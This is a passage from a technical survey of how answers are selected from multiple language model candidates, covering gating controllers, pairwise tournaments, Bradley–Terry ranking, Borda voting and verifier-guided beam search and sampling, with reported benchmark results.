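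Rakhsha and colleagues also sorted questions by the accuracy of the generator and the verifier. Replacing best-of-$N$ with best-of-$m$ hurt most where the generator was weak and the verifier accurate, because a small sample often misses the few correct candidates. Taking the most frequent winner helped most where both models were fairly good but best-of-$m$ was still unreliable. A developer with an excellent verifier and a weak generator may therefore do better with plain best-of-$N$.

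### Gating

A *gate* keeps the majority answer unless the evidence for the verifier's choice is strong enough. Agrawal and colleagues' odds threshold is a gate for yes-or-no verdicts. Liang and Kawaguchi's version estimates probabilities of success and can also sample more candidates before deciding.

Three small logistic models estimate the chance that the verifier's top candidate is correct, the chance that the majority answer is correct, and the chance that further sampling will lead to a correct answer. Their inputs include the verifier's score, its margin over the next candidate, the level of agreement in the pool and the budget already spent. The experimenters fit the models on one set of questions and calibrate their outputs on another. The controller then takes the option $u$ with the highest value of

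$$\hat p(u) - \lambda\, c(u) - \beta\, \hat\epsilon(u),$$

where $\hat p$ is the calibrated probability, $c$ the cost in computation, $\lambda$ the price of computation and $\hat\epsilon$ the typical error of the estimate in similar cases. Suppose the verifier's choice has an estimated 62% chance of being correct with a typical error of 0.10, and the majority answer has 58% with an error of 0.02. With $\beta = 1$ and equal costs, the values are 0.52 and 0.56, so the majority answer stands.

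In the experiments, the controller started with 4 candidates and could add more in stages, up to 48. The generators were three open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Computation figures are relative to best-of-48.

| Rule | MATH | AIME 2025 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 32 | 82.1% | 62.5% | 0.78 |
| Best-of-48 | 81.0% | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Majority vote over 48 | 82.4% | 64.6% | 1.00 |
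| Controller, uncalibrated | 81.9% | 60.8% | 0.61 |
| Controller, calibrated | 82.6% | 62.5% | 0.59 |
| Controller, calibrated, with error penalty | 82.4% | 62.8% | 0.55 |

The full controller matched the best fixed rule on MATH and trailed it by 1.8 points on AIME 2025, but used 45% less computation. Calibration raised accuracy by 0.7 and 1.7 points and slightly reduced computation. Removing the majority answer as an option lowered the average score, measured as accuracy minus a small penalty for computation, by 0.6 points. The experiment tests the gate together with adaptive sampling, so much of the reduction in computation may come from stopping early on easy questions.

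The controller also needs more preparation than a penalty or resampling does. Fitting it requires full pools of candidates for questions with known answers, and Liang and Kawaguchi estimate that it takes roughly 3,000 to 20,000 queries for the controller to save as much as fitting it uses. Changing the generator, verifier or prompt means fitting it again.

A gate also has fewer answers to choose from, because it can return only the majority answer or the verifier's choice. In the eight-candidate example, these are B and C, and both are wrong. The correct answer, A, comes second on both signals, so the controller could return it only after sampling more candidates, if A then took the lead in votes or received the highest score.

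## Tournaments and votes by rank

Selecting an answer with a pairwise judge requires a schedule of matches and a rule for picking one answer from the results. Match results and ranks have no scale, so a selection method can also use them to combine a verifier's scores with the generator's confidence without converting one to the other's scale.

### Why compare candidates

A verifier that reads candidates separately can give very different scores to equally good ones. *PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two nearly identical correct solutions to a problem about a hexagon. A verifier gave one solution a 0.0006 probability of being correct and the other 0.9999, while a pairwise judge accepted both.

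Liu and colleagues then trained a single-candidate verifier and a pairwise judge on the same questions with the same compute. On MATH, the pairwise judge was right 70.4% of the time and the verifier 67.7%. On olympiad problems, the figures were 64.2% and 56.9%. Part of this gain may come from the test itself, because every pair contained two different final answers, so the pairwise judge's input showed that at least one was wrong.

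Comparing candidates in matches also avoids the problem of scale. Log-likelihoods and verifier scores need weights before they can be added, but a match needs none because it has only a winner and a loser. *From What to Why* (2025) uses repeated elimination to cut 5,000 proposed conditions for a chemical reaction to 50. It gives a similar reason, that absolute scores are hard to calibrate across varied candidates.

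Pairwise judges are sensitive to the order of the candidates. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini preferred the first of two GPT-5.2 candidates only 32 to 36% of the time. They therefore judge each pair twice, once in each order, and choose at random if the verdicts disagree. Preferences can also be circular, with one candidate beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first, as happened in 2 to 11% of the triples they checked.

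### Formats and wrong verdicts

The table gives the number of comparisons for each format. The league row assumes four opponents per candidate, and the pivot row assumes two pivots.

| Format | Comparisons | For 8 candidates | For 32 candidates | Effect of one wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running champion | $N-1$ | 7 | 31 | Eliminates a candidate |
| Knockout | $N-1$ | 7 | 31 | Eliminates a candidate |
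| Double elimination | $2N-2$ or $2N-1$ | 14 or 15 | 62 or 63 | Uses up one of two allowed losses |
| Swiss | $\frac{N}{2}\lceil\log_2 N\rceil$ | 12 | 80 | Costs a win and changes later opponents |
| League, $M$ random opponents each | $NM$ | 32 | 128 | Changes one result in an average |
| Pivot, $k$ pivots | $N + k(N-k) + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$ | 21 | 93 | Can change which candidates become pivots |
| Round-robin | $\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$ | 28 | 496 | Moves one win |

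*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a running-champion format, in which the current best candidate meets the others one at a time. Early candidates may have to win many matches in a row, while the last needs only one win. If eight candidates are in random order and the best one wins any match with probability 0.8, it has about a 42% chance of winning the tournament.

A knockout pairs all the remaining candidates in each round, so the winner among eight needs only three wins. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives the best candidate's chance of winning as $p^m$ with $2^m$ entrants, if it wins each match independently with probability $p$. For $p = 0.8$, that is 51% with eight candidates and 33% with 32. The paper calls this an idealisation. The formula also understates the chance of returning a correct answer when several candidates are correct, because a correct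 answer still advances if the best candidate loses to another correct one. *Random Knockout Tournaments* (2016) proves for a special case that playing one match per round is the worst format for the strongest player.

Repeating matches can make a knockout more reliable. According to *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017), the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly best item with a given reliability grows only in proportion to the number of items. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

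A round-robin tolerates mistakes better than a knockout, in which one wrong verdict in the final can produce a wrong answer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that if the judge is right about every pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, the candidate with the most wins is correct. With $B$ incorrect candidates, each correct one has at least $B$ wins and each incorrect one has at most $B-1$. With three correct candidates and five incorrect ones, as in the eight-candidate example, a correct candidate still has the most wins after any single verdict is reversed.

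The pivot tournament of Kwok and colleagues needs fewer comparisons than a tournament that compares every pair. It first arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbours, so that each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second. The $k$ candidates with the highest average scores become pivots, and the tournament then compares every candidate with every pivot. The candidate with the highest average over all comparisons wins. A wrong verdict in the ring can keep a good candidate from becoming a pivot, but that candidate can still win overall. The method saves few comparisons when the pool is small, and none with three candidates, because the ring already contains every pair.

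In each comparison, this tournament gives a candidate a fractional win equal to the probability that it is preferred, as implied by the judge's two scores. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, that probability is at most 0.73, which it reaches when one candidate gets a perfect score and the other gets zero. The totals are therefore close to sums of score differences, and the size of the scores still matters.

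Guan and Du compared several tournament formats on 300 chess problems that ask for a legal destination square. With eight GPT-5.2 candidates per problem, accuracy was 70.0% for a knockout, 70.3% for Swiss, 72.3% for double elimination and 75.7% for a full round-robin. Perfect selection among the candidates would have scored 80.0%. The round-robin closed more than half of the gap between the knockout and perfect selection, although Guan and Du conclude that a knockout captures most of the available signal.

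### The Bradley–Terry model

When candidates have met different opponents, counting wins can be unfair. The Bradley–Terry model gives each entrant a strength $\theta$ and puts the strengths into the preference formula that Kwok and colleagues use for scores:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(\theta_a - \theta_b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Software fits the strengths so that the observed results become as probable as possible. A win over a strong opponent then counts for more than a win over a weak one. The basic fit breaks down for an unbeaten entrant, whose strength would grow without limit. Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Consistency*, prevent this with a penalty, and maximise

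$$\sum_{(a,b)} \big[q_{ab}\log\sigma(\theta_a-\theta_b) + (1-q_{ab})\log\sigma(\theta_b-\theta_a)\big] - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a \theta_a^2,$$

where $q_{ab}$ is the judge's probability that $a$ is better and $\lambda = 0.01$. The penalty acts as a prior belief that all entrants are equally strong.

Vote counts could replace that belief. If the penalty becomes $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a(\theta_a - \log n_a)^2$, then before any match the model's odds that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ are $n_a$ to $n_b$. $\lambda$ determines how many matches it takes to outweigh the votes.

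### Where the generator's confidence can enter

A knockout that includes every candidate already uses support. If the judge guessed at random, all $N$ candidates would be equally likely to win, so each answer's chance would equal its vote share. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, show what happens with a better judge. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a candidate surviving $i$ rounds is correct, and let $p$ be the judge's accuracy on pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate. Then

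$$q_{i+1} = q_i^2 + 2q_i(1-q_i)\,p = q_i + (2p-1)\,q_i(1-q_i).$$

With $q_0 = 0.375$ and $p = 0.7$, the chance rises to 47%, 57% and 67% over three rounds, and to 89% after six rounds, which require 64 candidates. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) also reports accuracy rising from round to round on MATH. The knockout needs the judge to be right more than half the time but, unlike majority vote, doesn't need the correct answer to be the most common one.

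There are more direct ways to use the generator's confidence. The table lists them together with the designs that only some experiments have tried.

| Design | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Enter every candidate | Gives common answers more chances to win | Published by Chen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Guan and Du |
| Enter one candidate per answer | Removes the influence of support | Tested by Yao and colleagues in similar form, as a baseline |
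| Shortlist answers by support | Excludes rare answers from comparison | Published by Yao and colleagues |
| Seed by support | Keeps the commonest answers apart in early rounds | Possible design |
| Break ties by support or likelihood | Uses confidence only when the judge cannot decide | Possible design |
| Add votes to match results | Lets either signal outweigh the other | Published by Yao and colleagues |
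| Use support as a prior on strength | Makes the judge overcome the vote | Possible design |

Guan and Du use random brackets. They break ties at random, as do Liu and colleagues. *From What to Why* breaks ties by its judges' summed confidence, not the generator's.

### A prior from the vote

In the eight-candidate example, answer A has three votes and B has four. Suppose a judge that is right 70% of the time compares A with B four times and prefers A three times. This set of verdicts has a probability proportional to $0.7^3 \times 0.3$ if A is correct and to $0.3^3 \times 0.7$ if B is. Taking the vote counts as the prior odds gives

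$$\frac{P(\text{A correct})}{P(\text{B correct})} = \frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{3-1} \approx 4.1.$$

If one of the two answers is correct, there is therefore about an 80% chance that it is A. Even a single verdict for A would have given it odds of 1.75 to 1.

The calculation assumes that an answer's chance of being correct is proportional to its vote share, which may be far from true. In the GSM8K figures of Agrawal and colleagues, an answer with three votes out of four was right about eight times as often as an answer with one vote, whereas proportionality would predict three times. When the generator repeats the same mistake on a question, the prior favours the wrong answer. The calculation also assumes that the judge is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, and it leaves out answer C.

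The assumption of independent verdicts is the most doubtful, because a judge asked again may repeat its mistake, as Heimdall did. On Terminal-Bench, Kwok and colleagues raised their judge's accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.4% by averaging 16 evaluations. If the 16 verdicts had been independent, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. If the four verdicts on A and B are worth only one independent verdict for A, the odds fall from 4.1 to 1.75.

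Varying the question helps more than repeating it. The software can compare different pairs of A and B candidates, of which this example has 12, or compare the same pair on different aspects.

### Knockouts against majority vote

Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 432,000 comparisons labelled by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each match, the judge writes out its reasoning and then marks each of the two candidates as correct or incorrect. If it marks both as correct, one advances at random, and if it marks both as incorrect, both drop out. Candidates with the same answer form a team and do not play each other. The table gives the results with 64 candidates per question.

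| Generator | MATH-500: majority vote | MATH-500: knockout | OlympiadBench: majority vote | OlympiadBench: knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8% | 65.6% | 23.3% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.0% | 80.4% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 73.6% | 77.4% | 36.7% | 37.8% |

The knockout beat majority vote in all nine comparisons on MATH-500 and in seven of nine on OlympiadBench, counting pools of 16 and 32 as well. The average gains were 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 on OlympiadBench. The paper's headline figure, a 40 to 60% relative improvement on hard problems, is measured against reward models that scored candidates separately, which did worse than majority vote on average.

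The judge is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which solves 73.6% of MATH-500 problems in one try, compared with 42.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. This may explain why the gain was largest for Llama-3.1-8B. In a smaller test with equal training, Liu and colleagues also used a single-candidate verifier to remove candidates it labeled wrong, then took a majority vote among the rest. This simpler combination scored 77.6 to 78.6% on MATH-500, 0.6 to 0.7 points below the knockout.

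Chen and colleagues used no trained judge. The same language model, or a mixture of two, generated the candidates and compared each pair several times. If the judge's accuracy is at least $p > 0.5$ on every mixed pair for a question, then with $N$ candidates and $K$ comparisons per match,

$$P(\text{failure}) \le (1-q)^N + \lceil\log_2 N\rceil\, e^{-2K(p-0.5)^2},$$

where $q$ is the generator's accuracy. The bound is loose. With $p = 0.7$ and eight candidates, pushing the second term below 2.5% takes 60 comparisons per match.

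Chen and colleagues prove a similar bound for the league format under a different condition, which neither implies the earlier one nor follows from it. Some correct candidate must have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one, but the bound holds even if the judge is consistently wrong about particular pairs.

On GPQA, the accuracy of a mixture of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B rose from 45% to 55% as the knockout grew to 64 candidates. The league reached 53% with 16 candidates. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, improved from 60% to 72% on GPQA-Diamond with 16 candidates. With the same number of candidates, the knockout beat majority vote for every generator except Llama-3.1-70B used alone.

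These knockouts took about five model calls per candidate for the mixture and three for QwQ-32B. The advantage remained after accounting for the extra calls, since the mixture's knockout with 8 candidates beat its majority vote with 64. In the league, accuracy levelled off once each of the 16 candidates had been compared with four or five others.

Accuracy stayed well below 100% because many questions did not meet the conditions. On questions where the judge had been right more than half the time in an earlier run, accuracy in new knockout runs rose from 55% to 80% as the pool grew. Knockouts helped more with engineering questions than with philosophy questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that comparing answers exposes errors in reasoning but cannot supply missing knowledge.

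### Voting by aspect within each match

Guan and Du use five prompts to compare each pair of solutions. One asks which solution has fewer mistakes, and another asks which has sounder logic. The solution that wins on more prompts advances. The table compares this method with majority vote and with a knockout that asks five times which solution is better. Each method chooses among eight candidates. HLE refers to 300 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions.

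| Generator | Questions | Majority vote | Same question five times | Five aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | AIME 2022–2026 | 96.7% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HMMT 2025–2026 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HLE | 48.0% | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Legal chess moves | 99.0% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2022–2026 | 66.0% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | HMMT 2025–2026 | 26.9% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
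| GPT-5.2 | HLE | 12.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Legal chess moves | 52.7% | 61.7% | 70.0% |

The knockout with aspects beat majority vote in seven of the eight rows. Without aspects, it lost in five rows, including all four with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a tournament alone does not reliably improve on voting. Asking the general question five times instead of once added only 0.7 to 3.2 points, which also suggests that repeated verdicts share their errors.

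The method needs 70 judge calls per question (seven matches, each judged on five aspects in two orders), while majority vote needs none. The judges were smaller models from the same families as the generators. With Qwen3-8B as the generator and GPT-5-mini as the judge, accuracy on AIME rose from 21.3% to 31.3%, but a majority vote over candidates generated by GPT-5-mini itself scored 53.3%.

Adding the generator's confidence could help on only some of these tasks. With 16 GPT-5.2 candidates, the tournament missed an available correct answer on 1.1% of HMMT problems, while 57.0% had no correct candidate. On HLE, it missed an available correct answer on 12.7% of questions and chose correctly on 15.3%.

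### Adding votes to match results

Yao and colleagues combine comparisons with a weighted vote. In the simpler of their two main versions, the score of answer $a$ is

$$S(a) = \mu \sum_{i \,:\, a_i = a} h_i + \sum_b \bar p(a, b),$$

where $h_i$ is the judge's separate score for candidate $i$, and $\bar p(a,b)$ is the average probability that the judge prefers a candidate ending in $a$ to one ending in $b$. Support enters through the first sum. The second uses averages, so it does not favour common answers. The other version, called Joint Consistency, also subtracts a penalty when candidates with the same answer do very differently against the same opponent.

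The experiments used $\mu = 0.5$. Only the first sum grows with the number of candidates, so the same $\mu$ gives the vote more influence in a larger pool.

The largest test used published solutions to four mathematics competitions, written by up to 58 models. The vote shares therefore measure agreement among models rather than one generator's confidence. A second test kept only the weakest models' solutions to AIME 2025, in groups of 3 to 30. The table shows averages over the settings in each test.

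| Rule | Four competitions | Weaker models, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 94.8% | 50.3% |
| Weighted vote | 96.5% | 56.9% |
| Knockout | 95.1% | 45.8% |
| Wins minus losses, per answer | 85.0% | 54.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, per answer | 86.2% | 55.2% |
| Joint Consistency | 97.1% | 61.9% |

The two per-answer rankings use the same comparisons as Joint Consistency but ignore support. On the four competitions, they scored 9 to 10 points below majority vote. Bradley–Terry beat majority vote with the 15 weakest models (76.3% against 54.7%) but did worse than it with the 30 weakest (60.7% against 83.3%). Joint Consistency did well in both cases, scoring 76.0% and 90.0%. This is good evidence that votes and comparisons correct different errors.

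The gain over a weighted vote is small when most questions are easy. On the four competitions, the gain came almost entirely from the 20 hardest questions, where it was 2.5 to 4.0 points.

Shortlisting the most common answers can raise or lower accuracy. On eight especially hard questions, comparisons alone scored 85.6% with the four most common answers and 63.1% with the 20 most common, though with so few questions, each is worth 12.5 points. With solutions from the ten weakest models, a shortlist of four excluded the correct answer on 5 of the 22 questions where at least one solution reached it. Expanding the shortlist to eight raised Joint Consistency's accuracy from 50.7% to 61.3%.

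Yao and colleagues also tested single generators on AIME 2025, with 64 candidates per question and gpt-oss-20b as the judge.

| Generator | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Joint Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0% | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.2% | 83.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 83.1% | 88.4% | 93.5% |

These gains are large, but some of them may come from the judge's ability to solve the problems itself. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-20b averaged 93.0% on AIME 2025 with a single candidate, although its setting here allowed little reasoning. The table shows how much comparisons add to a weighted vote, but it has no row for comparisons alone, so we can't tell how much the vote contributes.

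### Actions and whole runs

As with code, majority vote is rarely possible for an agent working in a command line. In *Mid-Harness*, Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter agent propose eight actions at each step, then judge them itself and choose one to execute. The agent solved 50.0% of the tasks in TerminalBench-Lite with a single proposed action per step, 51.0% when it chose from the whole list in one call, and 54.8% when it compared all 28 pairs.

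The comparisons produced about 126,000 tokens of judge output per run, while choosing from the list produced 600. A better judge mattered more than the format, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 68.0% by choosing from the list.

Kang and colleagues used the pivot tournament of Kwok and colleagues for a different purpose, to choose among completed runs. Choosing among seven runs this way was less successful than comparing actions within each run and then making one more attempt guided by a summary of the previous run. The second approach also had less than half the estimated token cost. The agent judged its own runs in the tournament, so a stronger judge might change the result.

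### Borda voting

Ranks can also replace scores without any matches. Borda voting, described earlier for consilience, gives the candidate at rank $R$ a vote of $(N - R + 1)^p$, so a larger $p$ favours the top ranks more. Yao and colleagues credit Zhewei Kang, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song's 2025 work with using this rule with the confidence measure self-certainty.

In Yao and colleagues' tests with $p = 2$, the rule did not improve on majority vote. On AIME 2025 it scored 76.6%, 80.0% and 83.1% with the three generators in the table above, 0 to 0.4 points below majority vote. On CRUXEval-O, which asks for the output of short Python functions, it was slightly behind majority vote at every pool size.

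When the ranks come from verifier scores, the same formula combines the verifier's ranking with each answer's support. In the eight-candidate example, $p = 1$ gives A a total of $7 + 6 + 5 = 18$, B $4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10$, and C 8. A wins for any $p$ between about 0.3 and 4.2. B wins below that range, and C wins above it.

Majority of the Bests is nearly a Borda vote with $p = m - 1$. Scorio computes the weight of the candidate ranked $k$ from the bottom as $k^m - (k-1)^m$, which for large $k$ is close to $m\,k^{m-1}$, or $k^p$ up to a constant factor. The recommended $m = \sqrt{N}$ therefore gives an exponent that grows with the number of candidates, from about 3 for $N = 16$ to about 10 for $N = 128$.

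### Merging two rankings

One way to combine two signals on different scales is to rank the answers by each signal and add the ranks. This doesn't require labelled questions or converting likelihoods into probabilities. It also works with negative scores, which cause problems in a weighted vote.

The price is that ranks discard the size of the differences. The eight candidates make the problem plain.

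| Final answer | Support | Rank by support | Mean verifier score | Rank by score | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.30 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 4 |

All three answers tie. B leads A by only one vote and trails it by 0.45 in mean score, but each difference counts as one place in the ranking. The weighted vote, which takes the size of the margins into account, gave A a clear win.

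Merging ranks candidate by candidate has the same weakness. Candidate 1 (answer A) ranks fifth by likelihood and second by verifier score, while candidate 5 (answer B) ranks second by likelihood and fifth by verifier score, so they tie for first place. Summing the rank points of all candidates with the same answer would bring back the double counting described earlier, and B would win.

Discarding margins helps when the order of the scores is more reliable than their sizes, but it hurts when most scores are nearly equal, because ranks treat a difference of 0.001 between neighbours the same as a difference of 0.5. With enough labelled questions, fitted weights can bring the verifier's scores and the generator's confidence to a common scale while preserving the margins.

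## Ranking unfinished answers during generation

A rule that chooses among finished candidates cannot return an answer that the generator never produced, so its accuracy cannot exceed pass@N. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from geometry in which every sampled candidate was wrong. The verifier gave a mistaken early step a score of 0.18, but the weighted vote used that score only after generation had finished. Guided generation scores unfinished candidates, so the system can spend its remaining computation on the promising ones.

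### Beam search with two signals

*Beam search* keeps a fixed number $k$ of unfinished candidates. In each round the generator proposes several next steps for each of them, and the software scores all the extended candidates and keeps the best $k$. With a verifier, the usual score for a candidate made of steps $s_1, \dots, s_t$ is

$$S(s_1, \dots, s_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t} \big[\log p(s_j \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{j-1}) + \beta\, v_j\big],$$

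where $v_j$ is the verifier's score for step $j$, or its logarithm, and $\beta$ is a weight. This is the weighted product score applied to part of a candidate.

In *GRACE*, Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) used a similar score but kept only one unfinished candidate at a time. They sampled several possible next steps and kept the one with the highest $(1-\beta)\log p + \beta D$, where $D$ comes from a small verifier. They trained the verifier without human labels by aligning wrong solutions with reference solutions to find the first wrong step. On GSM8K with FLAN-T5-Large, an early Google model, the method scored 34.3%, compared with 27.5% when likelihood alone chose the steps and 33.3% for a majority vote over 40 ordinary candidates. A majority vote over candidates generated this way reached 36.3%. On development questions, accuracy rose as $\beta$ increased from zero, then fell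 when $\beta$ became too large.

In *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) had the generator judge each of its own steps. They multiplied the step's likelihood by the probability the model gave to the verdict "correct", with equal weights on the two logarithms. When Codex wrote Python solutions to GSM8K problems, the product scored 80.2%, compared with 77.1% for likelihood alone and 74.5% for the verdicts alone.

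However, the search used about 27,700 tokens per question, while a majority vote over ordinary Python solutions scored 80.4% with 7,400. In a fairer comparison with Llama-2-13B, guided search followed by a vote scored 46.1% on GSM8K, and an ordinary vote with a slightly larger budget scored 41.8%. On two commonsense benchmarks, the guided version scored about half a point lower. Guided search helped more on longer solutions, as expected if it works by stopping errors before they accumulate.

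### How pruning loses diversity

Beam search discards candidates permanently. If the verifier overrates one step in a candidate, that candidate's extensions inherit much of its high score and can fill the whole beam within a few rounds. The surviving candidates then share most of their text, including the mistake, so a vote among them adds little.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyses a step with one correct extension and many wrong ones, all with equally noisy scores. The highest of several noisy scores tends to be an overestimate, which favours the wrong extensions because there are more of them. Keeping several candidates gives some protection, since a beam of width $k$ loses the correct extension only if at least $k$ wrong ones outscore it.

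Fadeeva and colleagues measured the diversity of candidate answers on 100 olympiad problems as one minus the average overlap in wording between candidates for the same problem. Diversity was 0.55 for ordinary sampling and 0.18 for beam search guided by step scores. The share of problems with at least one correct candidate was also lower, at 43% with beam search compared with 46% with ordinary sampling.

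Xie and colleagues preserve more variety by randomly choosing which unfinished answers to keep, with higher probabilities for higher scores. This does not help when the verifier rewards the wrong thing. In one of Fadeeva and colleagues' examples, a problem defines a sequence in which each term is one more than twice the previous term. Beam search wrote out term after term, each step scoring 1.000 for correctness, and never began the proof.

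### Sampling from a verifier-tilted distribution

Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency draws candidates at random from a distribution that the verifier has tilted towards correct ones. Let $v_t$ be the verifier's estimate that step $t$ is correct given that the earlier steps are, and let $r(y)$ be the product of these estimates over the whole candidate. The target is

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, r(y)^{\alpha}.$$

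Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary generator. With a calibrated verifier and $\alpha = 1$, the target is the generator's distribution restricted to correct candidates, by the same reasoning used to interpret the product score. Larger values give the verifier more weight.

To sample one step at a time, we need the target's probability for each possible next step. We get it by adding up the target over every way of finishing the candidate. The factors from earlier steps are the same for every choice, so they cancel, leaving

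$$p_\alpha(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \propto \underbrace{p(s_t \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})}_{\text{generator probability}} \cdot \underbrace{v_t^{\alpha}}_{\text{step correctness}} \cdot \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_{t+1} \cdots v_T)^{\alpha}\big]}_{\text{prospect}},$$

where the average runs over the generator's possible continuations. The *prospect* is what the beam search in the sequence example lacked. In this constructed example with $\alpha = 1$, it changes which step is most likely.

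| Next step | Generator probability | Step correctness | Prospect | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the problem | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.119 | 42% |
| Set up the key equation | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.162 | 57% |
| Apply a wrong formula | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 1% |

Computing the prospect exactly is intractable, as *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) notes for this family of methods. Fadeeva and colleagues train a second verifier to estimate it, and $\hat Q$ denotes this verifier's estimate. The training labels are generated automatically, as in *Math-Shepherd*, except that each label is the share of ten continuations that reached the correct answer.

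The method then builds each candidate as follows:

1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. The two verifiers score it, which gives a weight $w = (v_t\, \hat Q)^{\alpha}$ between 0 and 1.
3. The software accepts the step with probability $w$. If it rejects the step, the generator proposes another, up to a cap of $C$ proposals.
4. If the software rejects all $C$ proposals, it picks one of them with probability proportional to $w/(1-w)$.
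5. The chosen step joins the candidate, and the process repeats until the candidate is complete.

The method builds $N$ candidates independently, then takes a plain majority vote. The verifier has already influenced which candidates were generated, so weighting the votes by its scores would count its evidence twice.

In the constructed example, the software accepts a proposal 28% of the time on average, so with $C = 5$ it rejects all five with probability $0.72^5$, or about 19%. Proposals with low weights are more likely to be rejected, and the odds in step 4 correct for this.

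### The same target as a weighted vote

At $\alpha = 1$, an answer's share of the tilted distribution is proportional to its pooled product, and a weighted vote over ordinary candidates already estimates that product. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weighted vote is a case of *importance sampling*, which draws from one distribution and reweights the draws to represent another.

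Importance sampling becomes unreliable when the generator's distribution differs greatly from the target distribution. If only 2% of the generator's candidates are correct and the verifier is perfect, the target contains only correct candidates, but 60% of the time all 25 candidates in a weighted vote are wrong and get zero weight. Small mismatches at each step multiply, so the variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

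*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* corrects the mismatch during generation. It extends many unfinished candidates in parallel, weights each by how much its prospects have improved, and draws a new set in proportion to the weights, so that promising candidates are copied and poor ones are dropped. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) describes a simpler version that multiplies each candidate's weight by a process reward model's score for the newest step.

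Feng and colleagues rank unfinished candidates by the square root of the estimated prospect. They derive this as the choice that minimises the variance at each step when the generator proposes the steps, and in their tests it also worked better than the prospect itself. The table shows their results with 240 candidates per question, resampled in batches of 40. The result for the ordinary weighted vote is the best of three, each with a different verifier.

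| Generator | Questions | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Resampling, majority vote | Resampling, weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | GSM8K | 72.5% | 79.2% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| Llemma-7B | MATH-500 | 41.2% | 43.6% | 44.2% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-7B | GSM8K | 86.4% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | MATH-500 | 52.8% | 55.2% | 55.6% | 60.8% |

Resampling raised the plain majority vote by 2.8 to 5.6 points, so it improved the pool of candidates itself. Its lead over the ordinary weighted vote is harder to interpret because the verifiers differ. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which such resampling has accuracy guarantees, and identify a fundamental limit on every method of this kind.

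### Experiments with Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

Fadeeva and colleagues tested on five benchmarks: MATH-500, OlympiadBench, ScienceQA without pictures, CommonsenseQA and 100 Knights and Knaves logic puzzles. The generators had 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. One family of verifiers used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, and the other, ReProbe, used networks of about 20 million parameters that read the generator's internal state.

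Their method and beam search built five candidates with five proposals per step, while the votes and sequential Monte Carlo used 25 candidates. Each cell gives the average accuracy over the five benchmarks and the number of tokens generated per question, in thousands. Beam search used the estimated prospect as its score, then took a majority vote over the final beam.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ReProbe |
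|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.2%, 14.8 | 54.2%, 15.3 | 67.0%, 21.6 | 55.5%, 16.0 |
| Weighted vote | 59.4%, 14.8 | 55.3%, 15.3 | 70.2%, 21.6 | 55.0%, 16.0 |
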